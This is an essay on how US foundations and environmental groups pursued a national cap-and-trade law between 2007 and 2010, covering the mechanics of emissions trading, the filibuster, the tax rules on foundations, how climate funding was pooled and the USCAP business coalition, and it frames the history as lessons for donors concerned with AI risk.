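# Climate foundations' insider strategy, the 2010 failure of cap-and-trade, and the lessons drawn for AI-risk donors

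## Cap and trade, the Senate and what foundations may pay for

Between 2007 and 2010, a small number of foundations and wealthy donors financed a campaign for a national limit on greenhouse gas emissions in the United States. Large environmental organisations ran the campaign, several of them in alliance with corporate emitters through the United States Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). The House of Representatives passed a bill in June 2009 by 219 votes to 212. No such bill reached a vote on the Senate floor, and the Senate's Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up the attempt in July 2010. In *Naming the Problem*, the Harvard political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) argued that insider bargains could not have succeeded without a broader movement behind them. Funders and activists have disputed her diagnosis since. Donors who want laws against catastrophic risks from artificial intelligence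 now face much the same choice about what to fund.

### How cap and trade works

The House bill relied on cap and trade, in which the government sets a legal limit (the cap) on total emissions, lowers it over the years, and issues permits, called allowances, that add up to it. At the end of each year, a company must hold one allowance for every ton it emitted, and it may buy extra allowances from companies that have more than they need.

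Take two power plants that emit 100 tons each, under a cap of 160 tons. Between them they have to cut 40 tons. Cutting a ton costs $20 at the first plant and $60 at the second. If regulators order each plant to cut 20 tons, the first spends $400 and the second $1,200, or $1,600 in all. Now suppose that each plant starts with 80 free allowances and may trade. The first plant cuts all 40 tons, for $800, and sells the 20 allowances it no longer needs. The second buys them and goes on emitting 100 tons. Total emissions are 160 tons either way, but trading has halved the cost. (Any price between $20 and $60 an allowance leaves neither plant worse off than under equal cuts.)

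That $800 stays the same whoever holds the allowances at the start. What changes is who pays it, and the differences are large. Suppose allowances trade at $20:

- With 80 free allowances each, both plants end up $400 out of pocket.
- If the second plant gets all 160 free, it sells 60 of them and makes $1,200, while the first plant pays $2,000.
- If the government auctions all 160, each plant pays $2,000 and the treasury collects $3,200. It can use the money to cut other taxes, or return most of it to citizens in equal cheques, a design that goes by the name of cap and dividend.

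The economists Schmalensee and Stavins (2012) point out in *The SO2 Allowance Trading System* that lawmakers can hand out free allowances in whatever pattern wins the most support without loosening the cap or, in most conditions, raising the total cost. This makes allowances very useful for political bargaining. It is harder to tell who ultimately benefits from a free allowance. Where regulators base electricity prices on a utility's costs, as they did across the United States in 1990, the value should reach customers, but a utility that is free to charge market prices may keep it as a windfall.

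Offsets also let people outside the capped industries profit. An offset is a credit for an emissions cut made outside those industries, and a plant may use it in place of an allowance. Suppose a forest owner can store carbon for $10 a ton and the law lets the plants buy 20 offsets. The owner sells them at $20 each and makes a $200 profit, and the first plant now has to cut only 20 tons. But if the owner would have left the trees standing anyway, the offsets haven't reduced emissions, and actual emissions are 180 tons under a cap of 160.

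### The acid rain precedent

By 2007 American environmentalists could point to one large success with cap and trade. In the 1980s sulphur dioxide from coal-fired power plants was falling as acid rain on lakes and forests in the eastern United States and Canada. Members of Congress introduced more than 70 bills on the problem before 1989, but none passed. Most environmental groups wanted the government to make utilities install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from exhaust gas, and the utilities said the cost would ruin them.

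Scientists founded the Environmental Defense Fund (EDF) in 1967 to stop the use of the pesticide DDT by going to court, and its unofficial motto was "Sue the bastards". But it also employed economists, which was unusual for an environmental group at the time. Fred Krupp, who took over EDF in October 1984, had been curious about economic approaches to pollution since college, according to E&E News' *The epic journey of a modest proposal*.

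The operation that followed was very small. McCauley, Barron and Coleman (2008), in *Crossing the Aisle to Cleaner Air*, trace it to an evening in May 1988, when two EDF board members, Teresa Heinz and Wren Wirth, talked with their husbands, Senators John Heinz, a Pennsylvania Republican, and Tim Wirth, a Colorado Democrat, about how little the presidential candidates were saying on the environment. The senators raised $100,000 from foundations in a day and hired Robert Stavins, a former EDF economist, to direct Project 88, a report on market-based environmental policy. Its funders included the Carnegie Corporation of New York and the Richard King Mellon Foundation.

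The report had little effect on the 1988 election, but it mattered after George H. W. Bush won and needed a way to keep his promise to be the "environmental president". According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Political History of Cap and Trade*, Krupp telephoned Bush's new White House counsel, C. Boyden Gray, and proposed emissions trading as the answer to acid rain. Gray put EDF staff to work on drafting the legislation. One White House draft had no cap, only a limit on the rate of emissions at the dirtiest plants. EDF refused to go along, and Bush accepted a hard cap, which infuriated his chief of staff. Other environmental groups were angry too, and some tried to censure EDF for working with a Republican White House on an idea they considered heretical.

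The trading programme became law in the Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990, which passed the Senate by 89 to 11 and the House by 401 to 21, with 87 percent of Republicans in each chamber in favour. Schmalensee and Stavins report that sulphur dioxide emissions from power plants fell by 36 percent between 1990 and 2004, even though the plants generated 25 percent more electricity from coal. Estimates of the savings, compared with more prescriptive rules, range from 15 to 90 percent. Stavins helped to launch the policy, so he is not a detached judge of it, but he and Schmalensee draw the estimates from several research teams. They also acknowledge that about a third of the early cuts came from railway deregulation, an unrelated change that had made it cheap to ship low-sulphur coal from Wyoming and Montana to the Midwest.

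A foundation-funded report and a good contact in the White House had apparently broken a ten-year deadlock, so EDF and its allies understandably thought they had found a method. But the insiders also had help from outside pressure. McCauley and colleagues wrote their study in partnership with the Heinz family's philanthropies and tell the story largely through its main participants. Even in their account, north-eastern states and environmental groups were suing the federal government over acid rain, Canada was pressing for cuts, and the public was demanding action. The programme also covered a single industry, with about 3,200 generating units at its full extent, whereas a carbon cap would cover the whole economy.

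The parties had also changed. Only 4 percent of House Republicans voted for the 2009 climate bill, and many conservatives attacked cap and trade as "cap-and-tax", although earlier Republican administrations had championed it. Barack Obama had promised as a candidate in 2007 to auction every allowance, and his first budget message counted on the revenue. Schmalensee and Stavins suspect that this message helped the label catch on.

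### Sixty votes, or a budget bill

A bill needs only a simple majority to pass the Senate, but ending debate on it first takes 60 of the 100 votes, so 41 senators can block most legislation. This is called the filibuster. Senators no longer have to talk through the night to sustain one and can simply object, as Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer's Victory Preserves Democrats' Biggest Obstacle*. The 60-vote rule was still in force in December 2026.

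The filibuster had already stopped a cap-and-trade bill in 2008, when senators voted 48 to 36 to end debate, short of the 60 votes required. Supporters in 2009 also needed 60 votes. They would almost certainly need some Republicans, because Democrats from states that mined coal, pumped oil or burned a lot of coal for electricity were hard to win over.

Reconciliation, a procedure for budget measures, is a well-used way around the 60-vote bar. The House and Senate first adopt a budget resolution that instructs named committees to change spending, revenue or the debt limit. The Senate can debate the resulting bill for at most 20 hours, so supporters don't need 60 votes to end debate. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Reconciliation Process* (2026), Congress has considered 29 such bills since 1980 and enacted 24.

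The Byrd rule, however, limits what a reconciliation bill can contain. Any senator may object to a provision that does not change spending or revenue, or whose effect on the budget is merely incidental to another purpose. A successful objection removes the provision but leaves the rest of the bill intact, and overcoming the objection takes 60 votes. It is unclear how much of a carbon law would have survived. An auction of allowances raises money and plainly concerns the budget. The cap itself would have been more vulnerable, since an opponent could argue that its purpose was to cut pollution and that any revenue was a side effect.

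The Senate never tested the point. On 1 April 2009 it voted 67 to 31 for an amendment against using reconciliation for cap and trade, and 26 Democrats voted for it. The option formally remained open because the amendment did not bind the final budget agreement between the two chambers, as The Washington Times (2009) noted, but Grist (2009) reported that the vote had ended it. Reconciliation still needed a majority of senators, and only 31 had voted to keep it available.

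### What foundations may pay for

American tax law limits how philanthropists can try to influence politics, and the limits depend on the kind of organisation that spends the money.

Private foundations, which typically get their money from one family or company and make grants to others, face the tightest limits. Section 4945 of the Internal Revenue Code taxes a foundation 20 percent of any money it spends on lobbying or on influencing a particular election, and taxes any manager who knowingly agreed to the spending 5 percent of the same amount. Foundations may still pay for research and for educating lawmakers and the public about an issue.

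A foundation may also fund charities that lobby. The IRS's *General support grants to public charities* allows a foundation to support such a charity's work as a whole if it does not earmark the money for influencing legislation. The charity may later spend some of the grant on lobbying. Under the IRS's *Specific project grants*, a grant to a particular project may not exceed the part of the project's budget that does not go to lobbying. If a charity plans a $1 million climate project that includes $300,000 of lobbying, a foundation can give up to $700,000.

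Most of the environmental groups behind the climate bill were charities under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code, whose donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In return, such a charity may not make lobbying a "substantial" part of its activity, a term the law leaves vague, and may spend nothing for or against candidates. A charity can instead opt for fixed limits on its lobbying spending, which top out at $1 million a year regardless of its size. *The Too Polite Revolution*, which the Rockefeller Family Fund commissioned from the journalists Bartosiewicz and Miley (2013), found that EDF reported $896,377 of lobbying for 2009 and the Natural Resources Defense Council $768,037.

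Groups under section 501(c)(4) can lobby freely, and they can take part in elections as long as this is not their main activity. Several of the environmental charities had a 501(c)(4) affiliate, or "action fund", for this reason. Donors to these groups get no tax deduction, so the groups find it harder to raise money.

Corporate opponents faced no comparable limits on lobbying. In the two years before Obama took office, electric utilities and the oil and gas industry spent nearly $492 million on lobbying, while the environmental groups spent about $35 million. Bartosiewicz and Miley consider the tax rules a serious handicap, and the ban on election spending perhaps the most damaging of them. They are probably right about elections, since senators had little to fear or hope for from a group that could not spend money on their next race.

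The rules do much less to explain why foundations would favour experts over organisers. For tax purposes, lobbying means contacting lawmakers about specific legislation or urging the public to do so. Recruiting members in Ohio, training local leaders and holding monthly meetings about household energy bills are not lobbying in themselves. A foundation could fund them about as easily as it could fund an economic model of the allowance market.

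### Three ways to seek a law

An **insider strategy** seeks a law through expert reports, lobbying and bargains among elites, with little organised public pressure. Krupp's telephone call to Gray is a typical example. It cost almost nothing and depended on Krupp having something the White House wanted.

**Grassroots organising** means building lasting local groups whose members press their own legislators. A typical activity is a chapter meeting where twenty residents choose who will visit their senator's nearest office and who will go back the following month. Television advertising does not count, even when it changes opinions, because it leaves no group that can act on the next bill.

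In an **inside-outside strategy**, negotiators work in the capital while organised groups in the states and districts push in the same direction. For example, a lobbyist might offer a wavering senator a longer deadline for coal plants in the same week that union branches and churches from the senator's state visit to ask for a yes vote. The negotiators and the groups need to want roughly the same bill. If the churches find the longer deadline unacceptable, they may stop pressing for the bill even if the offer wins over the senator.

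## How a few foundations came to fund one plan, 2002–2008

In 2002 the William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, a Californian foundation funded by the Hewlett-Packard computer fortune, set up the National Commission on Energy Policy to find an energy policy that both parties could support. Hewlett's partners were the Pew Charitable Trusts, the MacArthur Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the Energy Foundation, according to the commission's *Reviving the Electricity Sector* (2003). Despite its name, the commission had no official standing. Its 16 members came from business, government, universities and non-profit groups, and one of its chairs was John Holdren, a Harvard physicist who later became Obama's science adviser.

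The idea was much like Project 88, but on a far larger scale. The commission consulted more than 200 outside groups and produced a 2,800-page technical appendix. In December 2004 it recommended a cap-and-trade system for the whole economy, to start in 2010.

It was a gentle cap, as the National Commission on Energy Policy's testimony to the United States Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources in July 2005 made clear. Emissions would have gone on rising through the 2010s, by 0.5 percent a year instead of 1.5 percent. Companies would have received 95 percent of the allowances free for the first three years. The plan also had a "safety valve", which let companies buy extra allowances from the government at a fixed price, at first $7 a ton. The two power plants in the earlier example, where cutting a ton costs $20 or $60, would both have paid the $7 and gone on emitting 200 tons between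 them. (The commission expected a large share of the early cuts to come from cheaper sources, such as industrial gases.)

Senator Jeff Bingaman, a New Mexico Democrat, asked the federal Energy Information Administration to analyse the plan the same month it came out. The agency estimated that the plan would cost households an average of $78 a year. By July 2005 Bingaman and the committee's Republican chairman, Pete Domenici, had persuaded the Senate to adopt its first resolution in favour of mandatory limits on emissions. It's hard to say how much the commission contributed to that, but its funders had reason to feel encouraged.

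Conservatives outside the Senate were less impressed. The Houston Chronicle's *Energy Experts Suggest New Guidelines on Mileage, Greenhouse Gases* quoted Iain Murray of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, who called the plan "global warming policy masquerading as energy policy". Critics like Murray did not accept that the panel was bipartisan.

### What *Design to Win* advised

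The commission had written a policy for one country, but in 2006 Hewlett and several other funders hired consultants to work out where in the world donors' money could prevent the most emissions. The result was California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007). Its six sponsors were Hewlett, Packard, the Energy Foundation, the Doris Duke Charitable Foundation, the Joyce Foundation and the Oak Foundation.

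The consultants worked with colleagues from the Stockholm Environment Institute and sought advice from more than 150 experts. They estimated that to keep warming below 2 degrees Celsius, the world had to emit 30 billion tons less in 2030 than forecasts implied. Known measures that cost less than $100 a ton could achieve about 25 billion tons of that cut. The consultants then gave priority to preventing what would be hardest to undo later, such as new coal plants and cleared forests, and to the places with the most emissions to cut: the United States, the European Union, China, India and the tropical forests. The resulting list of measures would cut emissions by 11 billion tons a year.

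The report called for about $600 million a year in donations to pursue that list, or roughly five cents for each ton. No one can cut emissions that cheaply, so the sum makes sense only if donors pay for the work of changing laws and regulations, and companies and consumers then pay for the cuts. This is the basic argument for putting climate philanthropy into policy. It is a strong argument, but if the law fails to pass, the donations buy no cuts.

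*Design to Win* treated a carbon price as nearly inevitable in the United States and Europe, with only the "when" and the "how" undecided. It ranked a successor to the Kyoto treaty as the most highly leveraged opportunity, followed by a strict American law. It also warned against safety valves, although Hewlett, which sponsored the report, had also sponsored a commission that recommended them.

The report recommended that funders educate voters and "forge diverse stakeholders into broad coalitions for energy reform", although later critics accused the funders of forgetting the public. But the report's plan relied mainly on the media to educate voters, and its budget has no separate line for local organising.

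Writers disagree about what the report asked donors to spend:

- Skocpol describes an *additional* $600 million a year.
- Bartosiewicz and Miley give a range of $525 million to $660 million a year, without calling it additional.
- Nisbet (2018), in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years*, has total giving triple from $210 million to more than $600 million.

Skocpol is right that the report called for about $600 million in additional money, which would have brought the total to roughly $800 million. The request appears twice in the text. The confusion probably comes from a table that lists $525–660 million as "needed" beside $176.6 million of current spending (the part of the $210 million that already went to the report's priorities) without showing whether the larger figure includes the smaller.

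Bartosiewicz and Miley also write that $80–100 million should have gone to carbon policy, "especially in the United States". That figure is the sum of two lines in the table, $60–70 million to get strong carbon policies adopted and $20–30 million for groundwork such as measuring emissions. Both lines also cover treaties and foreign countries. Together they make up about 15 percent of the request, roughly what the report recommended for new buildings and appliances alone. Skocpol reads the report as a quest for strategic unity among funders, which seems fair, but it did not recommend that they rely entirely on one American bill.

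### ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation

In 2008 Hewlett, Packard and the McKnight Foundation of Minnesota pledged more than $1.1 billion over five years to launch ClimateWorks, a new foundation that would pass the money to other groups. The Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics* calls Hewlett's $500 million commitment the largest grant in the foundation's history. McKnight promised $100 million, according to MPR News' *McKnight contributes $100M to fight climate change* (2009), though Insurance Journal (2009) reported that the Energy Foundation would share in that money. These figures imply that Packard pledged roughly $500 million.

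The head of ClimateWorks was Hal Harvey, an engineer who had been involved in nearly every earlier stage. He founded the Energy Foundation in 1991 as a joint fund for several large foundations. As director of Hewlett's environment programme, he led the creation of the National Commission on Energy Policy and then sat on the committee of funders that oversaw *Design to Win*.

ClimateWorks paid the consulting firm McKinsey nearly $45 million, primarily for a strategy to cut emissions as much as possible by 2030. *Once the "800-Pound Gorilla," ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) recounts that the strategy divided the work into a grid of six regions and five economic sectors, which staff called the "Sudoku", and estimated the possible cuts in each of the 30 squares. A grid like this can show where emissions could be cut, but not whether 60 senators will vote for the policy needed to cut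 them.

Harvey's old organisation, the Energy Foundation, was the main American outlet for ClimateWorks money. It raised $193 million in 2008 and 2009, and about $160 million of that came from four sources: ClimateWorks ($84 million), Hewlett ($41 million), the Sea Change Foundation ($27 million) and Packard ($7 million). The hedge fund manager Nathaniel Simons founded Sea Change in 2006 to work on climate change. ClimateWorks got its own money largely from Hewlett and Packard, so most of the $160 million came from just three foundations.

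Here is how money could travel from a donor to an advocacy group:

1. On 21 July 2008 Hewlett awarded ClimateWorks $461,095,182 over five years, as general support with no particular project attached. The exact sum is in the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Foundation* grant record.
2. ClimateWorks gave the Energy Foundation $84 million across 2008 and 2009.
3. In 2009 the Energy Foundation gave the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC) $725,000 in three grants. One paid for media work on federal climate and energy issues ($150,000), one for advancing greenhouse gas regulations ($200,000), and one for putting regulations into practice and sharing lessons from regional programmes ($375,000).

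Nobody can trace a particular dollar through these accounts, and only the smallest of the NRDC grants mentions federal climate issues by name. The NRDC also received money more directly from the same circle of funders, including $2.9 million from Sea Change and $550,000 from Packard in 2009. David Hawkins of the NRDC and Jonathan Pershing of the World Resources Institute had been scientific advisers to *Design to Win*, and both organisations belonged to USCAP.

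In 2008 the 2002 commission merged into the Bipartisan Policy Center, a think tank led by Jason Grumet, the commission's former executive director. The center received more than $6 million from Hewlett in 2009 and $8.2 million from ClimateWorks, of which $6.5 million was for a "U.S. carbon cap project".

The donors in the pool did not all have the same goal. Ron Kroese, who ran McKnight's environmental programme, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that McKnight had no part in the push for national cap and trade. He said it had joined because Hewlett and Packard convinced it that ClimateWorks was the best way to help the Midwest. Yet McKnight's president, Kate Wolford, told MPR News in 2009 that cap and trade was among the policies the money would promote. Both accounts can be true, because a foundation that gives general support to a regranter helps pay for whatever the regranter chooses.

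### How much money, and in how few hands

The Climate and Energy Funders Group, a network of foundations, collected figures from its members on climate and energy giving worldwide. Bartosiewicz and Miley report the totals and how many foundations they cover, and the averages below are calculated from those figures.

| Year | Total giving | Foundations reporting | Average per foundation |
|---|---|---|---|
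| 2004 | $56 million | 26 | $2.2 million |
| 2006 | $120 million | 47 | $2.6 million |
| 2008 | $394 million | 64 | $6.2 million |
| 2009 | $602 million | 14 | $43 million |
| 2010 | $630 million | 15 | $42 million |

The elevenfold rise over six years is unreliable as a growth rate because the set of reporting foundations changed. Some of the increase up to 2008 reflects more foundations reporting. After 2008 only 14 or 15 reported, so the later totals leave out many smaller funders. Those totals may also count some money twice, once when Hewlett gives it to ClimateWorks and again when ClimateWorks passes it on. Still, climate giving almost certainly rose. Members of the Environmental Grantmakers Association, another funders' network, gave 13.7 percent of their grant money to climate and energy work in 2007 and 31.9 percent in 2009.

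Much of the $1.1 billion pledge went to work other than passing cap and trade in the Senate. The foundations in the survey spent about $99 million on American federal and state climate policy in 2009 and 2010 combined, including state programmes such as California's. This was 8 percent of their total for the two years. In 2009 the Energy Foundation spent nearly $30 million in China and $15.6 million on efforts to cap or price carbon in the United States. ClimateWorks estimates that nearly 20 percent of its 2008 spending, around $15 million, went to American cap and trade, a larger share than *Design to Win* had proposed for carbon policy worldwide. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change* (2018) also notes that ClimateWorks and the Energy Foundation spent much of their money overseas.

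Money also came from donors other than the foundations. Julian Robertson, a retired hedge fund manager on EDF's board, gave EDF more than $40 million for climate work between 2005 and 2009. The charitable trust of another board member, Robert W. Wilson, gave nearly $24 million in general support between 2008 and 2010. The full cost of the campaign is unknown because the environmental groups don't publish their spending on individual bills.

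In 2008, five foundations supplied nearly half of all American foundation giving for the environment, and five recipients received more than a third of it, according to Foundation Center figures that Bartosiewicz and Miley cite. Ten years earlier, the top five recipients had received 13 percent.

The 2008 figure needs some care because ClimateWorks, the top recipient, passed its money on to many other recipients. Total environmental giving that year was $1.9 billion. If the Foundation Center counted Hewlett's $461 million grant in full, ClimateWorks alone accounts for about 24 percent of the total.

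Nisbet tallied $368 million in grants from foundations aligned with *Design to Win* and found that 25 groups received more than half of the money. Almost all of the 25 were professional national organisations that specialised in legal and policy analysis, and EDF, the NRDC and the Bipartisan Policy Center were among the largest recipients. Very few grants paid for grassroots organising. Environmental groups attacked other parts of Nisbet's original study but did not dispute the total or the number of recipients. Nisbet's 2018 article dates the grants to 2008–2011, while Bartosiewicz and Miley date them to 2008–2010. The earlier end date is more plausible, since Nisbet first published the tally in 2011.

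### Why the bet looked sound

The funders could point to a record of support in the Senate. In October 2003, John McCain, an Arizona Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Connecticut Democrat, forced a vote on an economy-wide cap on emissions. It lost 43 to 55, a respectable result for a first attempt. Six Republicans voted for it, while ten Democrats from states dependent on fossil fuels voted against it. A revised version lost 38 to 60 in 2005. In 2008, 48 senators voted to end debate on a bill whose lead sponsors were Lieberman and John Warner, a Virginia Republican.

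Supporters argued that at least six absent senators would have joined them in 2008 if the vote had been close, bringing their total to 54, and they expected to gain more votes in the November elections. Skocpol calls this "a bit of whistling in the dark". Even the 48 votes to end debate may overstate support for the bill, since a senator can vote to end debate and still oppose the bill itself. Still, a campaign that believed it had 54 votes and expected to gain more could reasonably plan for 60.

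McCain mattered more than any other senator. He had sponsored the first two bills, and he kept supporting cap and trade in principle during his 2008 presidential campaign, even while rivals for the Republican nomination attacked it. Once he became the nominee, environmentalists could expect a friendly president whoever won, because Obama had also promised a cap. "We invested a lot in John McCain," one of them told Skocpol. But McCain stayed on the campaign trail and missed the 2008 vote.

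Support for climate action also seemed to be growing outside Washington. In 2006 Arnold Schwarzenegger, California's Republican governor, signed a law requiring a 25 percent cut in the state's emissions by 2020. In the Pew Charitable Trusts' *Climate of Agreement* (2007), one person describes action as "just snowballing in the states". More than two-thirds of Americans told pollsters in 2007 that people were causing global warming at least as much as nature was.

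The weakest part of the case was the belief that businesses could persuade Republicans to vote for a carbon cap. The acid rain law seemed to support this belief, since George H. W. Bush had won over most Republicans in Congress with a market-based policy. Large companies were now asking for a carbon cap, and the campaign expected Republicans to listen to them. Skocpol writes that the campaign "simply assumed" this would work.

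There was already evidence against the plan. According to figures in Bartosiewicz and Miley, the rate at which Republicans in Congress backed environmental bills fell from 27 percent in 1973 to 19 percent in 1994, and by 2004 it was down to 10 percent. Mitt Romney, a former governor whom environmentalists had courted, attacked cap and trade in the 2008 primaries as a big tax increase. This should have made donors less confident that a few chief executives could reverse the decline in Republican support. It didn't make the attempt foolish, and Skocpol herself says that nothing about it looked irrational when Obama took office.

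### The case for pooling, and its cost

Pooling money had practical advantages. Kroese told Bartosiewicz and Miley that funders wanted to know their money was well spent, and that giving larger sums to one organisation kept costs down. It also helped grantees, who Nisbet explains could "shop at one source" instead of pitching to a series of foundations. Changing national policy is also expensive, and Larry Kramer, a later president of Hewlett, says in an article by Susan Drake Swift that Hewlett could not do it without other funders.

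The strongest objections came from people who knew the funders well. Betsy Taylor, an adviser to environmental donors who had chaired the board of the grassroots coalition 1Sky, told Bartosiewicz and Miley that the Energy Foundation, Hewlett, Sea Change and ClimateWorks "all fund each other" and relied on the same handful of advisers. Even if those advisers were brilliant, Taylor argued, the structure encouraged groupthink. Jigar Shah, who founded the solar company SunEdison, said that under such an arrangement environmental groups work towards a solution that someone else has already chosen. (Shah was not a neutral observer, because USCAP had left solar companies out.)

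Whether pooling money works better than splitting it depends on how much halving a campaign's budget reduces its chance of success. Suppose one fully funded campaign has a 30 percent chance of getting a law passed. If donors instead fund two campaigns at half the budget each, and the two succeed or fail independently, the odds that at least one succeeds are better as long as each has a chance above about 16 percent. Splitting the money between two lobbying operations aimed at the same senators probably wouldn't improve the odds, since they'd duplicate each other's work and fail for the same reasons. Pairing a lobbying operation with an organising drive in the states is more promising, because the drive might win over senators whom the lobbyists can't.

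It is less clear that the donors pushed anyone into cap and trade. Critics had complained since at least 2002 that the Energy Foundation pressured its grantees to conform. In Nisbet's summary, they charged that it marginalised consumer groups and activists and warned grantees who questioned its objectives that they might lose funding. But Nisbet also cites Delfin and Tang's 2007 analysis of grants, which found that the same foundations supported local activists as well as national centrist groups and that their giving was much more complicated than the critics claimed. In 2009 the Energy Foundation gave $300,000 to the BlueGreen Alliance Foundation and $275,000 for a veterans' network on climate and energy, which doesn't fit well with the view that it funded only a small circle of insiders.

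EDF needed no persuading, since it had promoted emissions trading for two decades before ClimateWorks existed and its president had built a career on working with business. In cases like this, the funders chose groups that already agreed with them, and the money made those groups larger. The grants probably had more influence on organisations without a settled plan, which could see where the money was going. They must also have affected groups that wanted to do something else, such as organise voters in coal states, and found few large funders left to ask.

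ClimateWorks had trouble even bringing funders together. Hewlett and Packard later commissioned a case study of its early years, which concluded that it had failed to attract other funders and had not been receptive enough to feedback, according to *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course*. Donors who weren't already involved saw little reason to join a plan they hadn't helped make.

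## The corporate bargain and the two votes that mattered, 2007–2010

To pass cap-and-trade, EDF, the NRDC and their allies needed a majority in the House and 60 votes in the Senate. They planned to win both through USCAP, their coalition with large companies.

### A coalition of chief executives

Bartosiewicz and Miley trace USCAP to conversations that began in 2004 between Fred Krupp of EDF, Jonathan Lash, the president of the World Resources Institute, and Jeffrey Immelt, the chief executive of General Electric (GE). GE was preparing to launch a line of cleaner products, on which Lash had advised, and Krupp urged Immelt to consider a mandatory cap with trading. Immelt expected tougher rules anyway, and GE stood to gain from them as the country's largest maker of wind turbines. In 2006 Immelt told Krupp and Lash that he was ready for a coalition to call for a law. They had dinner with leaders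 of the Pew Center on Global Climate Change, a policy group that already ran a council of corporations, and together drew up the coalition's goals and a list of companies to invite.

Much of this account comes from *The Climate War*, a 2010 book by the journalist Eric Pooley, who had close access to the coalition's leaders and, as Skocpol notes, later became a senior vice president at EDF. Some of the dates are uncertain. The dinner supposedly took place in late 2006, but staff of the member organisations were already meeting that July.

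The coalition went public in January 2007 with four environmental groups and ten companies. NRDC's *Major Businesses and Environmental Leaders Unite to Call for Swift Action* lists four power companies (Duke Energy, PG&E, FPL Group and PNM Resources), four manufacturers (General Electric, DuPont, Caterpillar and Alcoa), the oil company BP America and the bank Lehman Brothers. Duke was probably the most politically valuable company because it ran twenty coal-burning power plants. Its chief executive, Jim Rogers, had worked with Krupp on the acid rain law while running another utility. By the end of 2008, USCAP had 32 members, including ConocoPhillips, Shell and several manufacturers.

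Members' chief executives had to take part, and each member paid up to $100,000 a year. Their staff met at the Washington offices of the Meridian Institute, a mediation firm, and went through the plan point by point. Nothing went into the plan until everyone agreed. Michael Parr, DuPont's senior manager of government affairs, recalled all-day meetings and "literally thousands of hours in that room".

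The environmental groups wanted a price on carbon and emissions 25 to 40 percent below 1990 levels by 2020, the range the UN's climate science panel gave for developed countries. They also wanted to use the companies' influence with members of Congress from places that mined or burned coal.

The companies believed a law was coming and wanted to help write it. Each also had something specific to protect:

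- Electric utilities wanted the largest share of free allowances, in proportion to their past emissions.
- Oil refiners wanted a sizeable share too.
- The mining company Rio Tinto had invested in carbon capture and stood to gain from subsidies for it.
- DuPont had already cut its emissions by 72 percent since 1990, so it could live with a stricter cap than Duke, which was the country's fourth-largest emitter of carbon dioxide in 2009.

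The companies gained another reason to hurry in April 2007, when the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could regulate greenhouse gases under the existing Clean Air Act. The agency's rules might change with every president, and states such as California were writing their own. A single federal trading system could replace all these rules. Peter Darbee, the head of PG&E, warned that after 2008 companies might face "solutions less sensitive to the needs of business".

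The consensus rule gave every member a veto over the plan, but it didn't require anyone to support a bill. When the Senate took up the Lieberman-Warner bill in 2008, only six of the companies and three of the environmental groups backed it. Rogers praised an earlier bill with a safety valve, which USCAP's environmental members opposed. Many of the companies also belonged to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce or to the main trade associations for oil companies and manufacturers, all of which opposed climate legislation. Senators would therefore have heard both support and opposition from business, sometimes from the same company.

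### The Blueprint and its absentees

After two years of talks, USCAP released its *Blueprint for Legislative Action* on 15 January 2009, five days before Obama took office. The 24-page document called for cap and trade with substantial offsets and, at first, many free allowances.

USCAP's *Summary Overview* (2009) gives the targets as a percentage of 2005 emissions: 97–102 percent in 2012, 80–86 percent in 2020, 58 percent in 2030 and 20 percent in 2050. The country emitted nearly 20 percent more in 2005 than in 1990, so the 2020 target was within about 5 percent of the 1990 level. The environmental groups had entered the talks hoping for at least 25 percent below that level. They did get a mandatory cap and an 80 percent cut by 2050, with most of the reductions in the later decades. The summary called the targets affordable only with a "robust" supply of offsets and other measures to hold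 down costs.

USCAP never invited the leading wind and solar companies to join. Nikki Roy of the Pew Center said the coalition had deliberately avoided the "usual suspects" and recruited companies with something to lose. That makes sense if the aim is to impress a senator from a coal state, but it gave a veto to the businesses with the most to lose from a strict cap and left those with the most to gain without one.

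Southern Company and American Electric Power, the country's two largest emitters of carbon dioxide, also refused to take part in the plan. They were among the companies that stood to lose the most from it.

The National Wildlife Federation quit just before the Blueprint's release. Jeremy Symons, its senior vice president, said that it was the wrong time to offer a compromise and that the plan needed to be stronger. Its departure probably explains why NRDC's *Business and Environmental Leaders Release Landmark Blueprint for Climate Protection Legislation* (2009) credits the Blueprint to 26 corporations and five environmental groups, a total of 31 members rather than 32.

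Handley (2009), in *USCAP Blueprint Chorus Sings Complex Tune to Half-Empty Caucus Room*, collected some of the first outside reactions to the plan. Joseph Romm of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats, called it weak and "coal-friendly", and a writer on a Greenpeace blog accused the chief executives of seeking a plea bargain. Kierán Suckling of the Center for Biological Diversity later criticized the groups' tactics, telling Bartosiewicz and Miley that environmentalists should negotiate with industry only after beating it a few times, and that USCAP's groups had negotiated with companies that felt no threat. This understates the pressure from the Supreme Court ruling, which worried the companies a good deal, though the environmental groups were offering to bargain that threat away.

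### Waxman and Markey write a bill

Henry Waxman, a California Democrat, led the bill in the House. He had just taken the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee from John Dingell, who was friendlier to industry. Waxman held a hearing on the Blueprint the same morning that USCAP released it. Some members of the coalition regretted this almost at once, because they had wanted to look bipartisan. Roy thought that they lost much of their bipartisan credibility by not insisting on a later date.

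Waxman wanted to go further than USCAP and, according to Pooley, told Krupp to push for stricter targets. Krupp answered that the companies could be flexible on targets if they got free allowances to hold down costs. Waxman was surprised to hear this argument from an environmentalist. John Passacantando, a former head of Greenpeace USA, said more bluntly that nothing is easier to sell to Congress than a weaker bill.

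On 31 March Waxman and Edward Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat who chaired the relevant subcommittee, published a 648-page draft. It left out the most contentious matter, who would get the allowances. Waxman then met with individual companies to settle their industries' shares.

The coalition's influence on the result is easy to see in the national goals. The figures below are emissions as a percentage of 2005 levels. Those for the House bill come from the Congressional Research Service's *Climate Change*, which compares the House and Senate bills.

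| Year | USCAP Blueprint | House bill |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 97–102% | 97% |
| 2020 | 80–86% | 80% |
| 2030 | 58% | 58% |
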